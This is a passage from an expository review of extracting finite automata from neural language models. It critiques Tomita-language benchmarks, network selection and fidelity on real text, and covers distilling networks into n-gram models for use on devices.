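Size alone doesn't explain the poor results on real data. The school reader had only ten symbols, and the extracted automata still did worse than a trigram model. A more basic difference is that a Tomita language has a small set of states that summarizes the past perfectly, so a method that finds them gets everything right. The calculations for news text show that a machine that remembers only two words has no such states, and that most of the gap would remain even with the best probabilities.

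Another reason is how the networks were selected. Wang and Niepert applied their method to a Tomita language only if an ordinary GRU reached 100% training accuracy within an hour. This excluded languages 5 and 6, so their perfect results cover the five languages on which training was easiest. Dave and colleagues added training data to help small networks learn languages 3 and 6, and they set the number of hidden units to multiples of the number of states in the true automaton. An experimenter with real data can't choose the number of units this way, because there is no true automaton whose states can be counted. Hou and Zhou's networks for film reviews were between 65% and 82% accurate, so a requirement of perfect accuracy would have excluded all of them.

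The last complaint is that researchers have been using the same seven Tomita languages for more than thirty years. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* calls them an often used benchmark and tests languages 3 and 7. Pert and colleagues include five of them but focus more on other tasks because they consider these languages simpler. Researchers could adjust cluster numbers and thresholds until a method gives the seven known answers. This is plausible, but none of the reported figures measures how much it has inflated the success rates. Showing such inflation would require a method with settings fixed in advance to do well on the Tomita languages and badly on new languages of the same size.

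### What known answers reveal

Hou and Zhou's experiments are also the best argument for keeping the small languages as benchmarks. Before trying their method on film reviews, they tested it on Tomita language 4, the strings without three consecutive 0s, whose true automaton has four states. They trained the networks on 3,000 strings of 5 to 20 symbols and counted how many clusters the extracted automaton needed before its accuracy first reached 70%.

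| Network | Average clusters needed for 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| MGU | 13.6 |
| LSTM | 31.8 |
| Simple recurrent | 72.2 |
| GRU | 159.4 |

These figures are for ordinary k-means. Three of the five GRUs never reached 70% with up to 200 clusters, and Hou and Zhou counted each as 201. The 70% target was also low. If the test strings were uniformly random, about 57% of them contained 000, so a machine that rejected every string would be right about 57% of the time.

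Language 4 is easy for other methods, including those of Weiss and colleagues and of Merrill and Tsilivis, so the difficulty must lie in Hou and Zhou's networks or their extraction method. Neither was perfect, and the networks themselves made mistakes on this language. The film-review results alone could not show whether 75% fidelity is the most that a readable machine can achieve on real text. The failure on language 4 makes it at least as likely that better training or a better extraction method would do well above 75%.

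*In-Context Language Learning* also relied on knowing the true language to show that its transformers' predictions were closer to those of a trigram model than to the true language. With real text, the experimenters could have measured the distance to the trigram model but not the distance to the true language.

So failure on a small language is stronger evidence than success. A method that can't recover a four-state machine from a network that has learned it is unlikely to give a trustworthy machine for a harder task, while a method that succeeds has only met a minimum requirement. Only two of the studies above tested the same method on both Tomita languages and real text, and they don't establish how well results on the languages predict results on text. Hou and Zhou's method did poorly on both, while Wang and Niepert's did very well on the languages but has no fidelity figure for the reviews.

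### When an approximate machine is enough

Defenders of extraction can also reply that a machine can be useful without copying the whole network. The hidden Markov models used to steer language models are an example. A poor estimate makes the steering less effective, but the language model still generates the text.

The news automaton improves only slightly on the trigram model, but it needs no extra computation at run time because the two machines have the same structure and size. *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019) uses this method to turn a neural model into an n-gram model that runs quickly on a user's device. For that purpose, a drop in perplexity from 144.4 to 140.8 is useful, and the LSTM's much lower perplexity of 60.5 doesn't matter if the LSTM is too large for the device.

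The reply is weaker when the purpose is to explain a network or check that it is safe to use. Hou and Zhou suggest that automata could replace networks in applications that need trust, including those where lives are at stake. An automaton that disagrees with its network on a quarter of the inputs may be a reasonable replacement if it is accurate enough on the task itself. Theirs were 59% to 74% accurate on average, and a word-count classifier would probably have done better. Such an automaton mispredicts the network too often to check anything that matters, unless its mistakes are confined to inputs that the user can identify.

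That last condition suggests a more modest use, extracting a machine for a limited set of inputs and claiming nothing about the rest. One way to choose the set is to take inputs whose predictions stay the same across training runs, since Nguyen found that these predictions were usually the ones that simple rules could describe. The experimenter would still have to fix the set before measuring fidelity, and test an n-gram model on it too.
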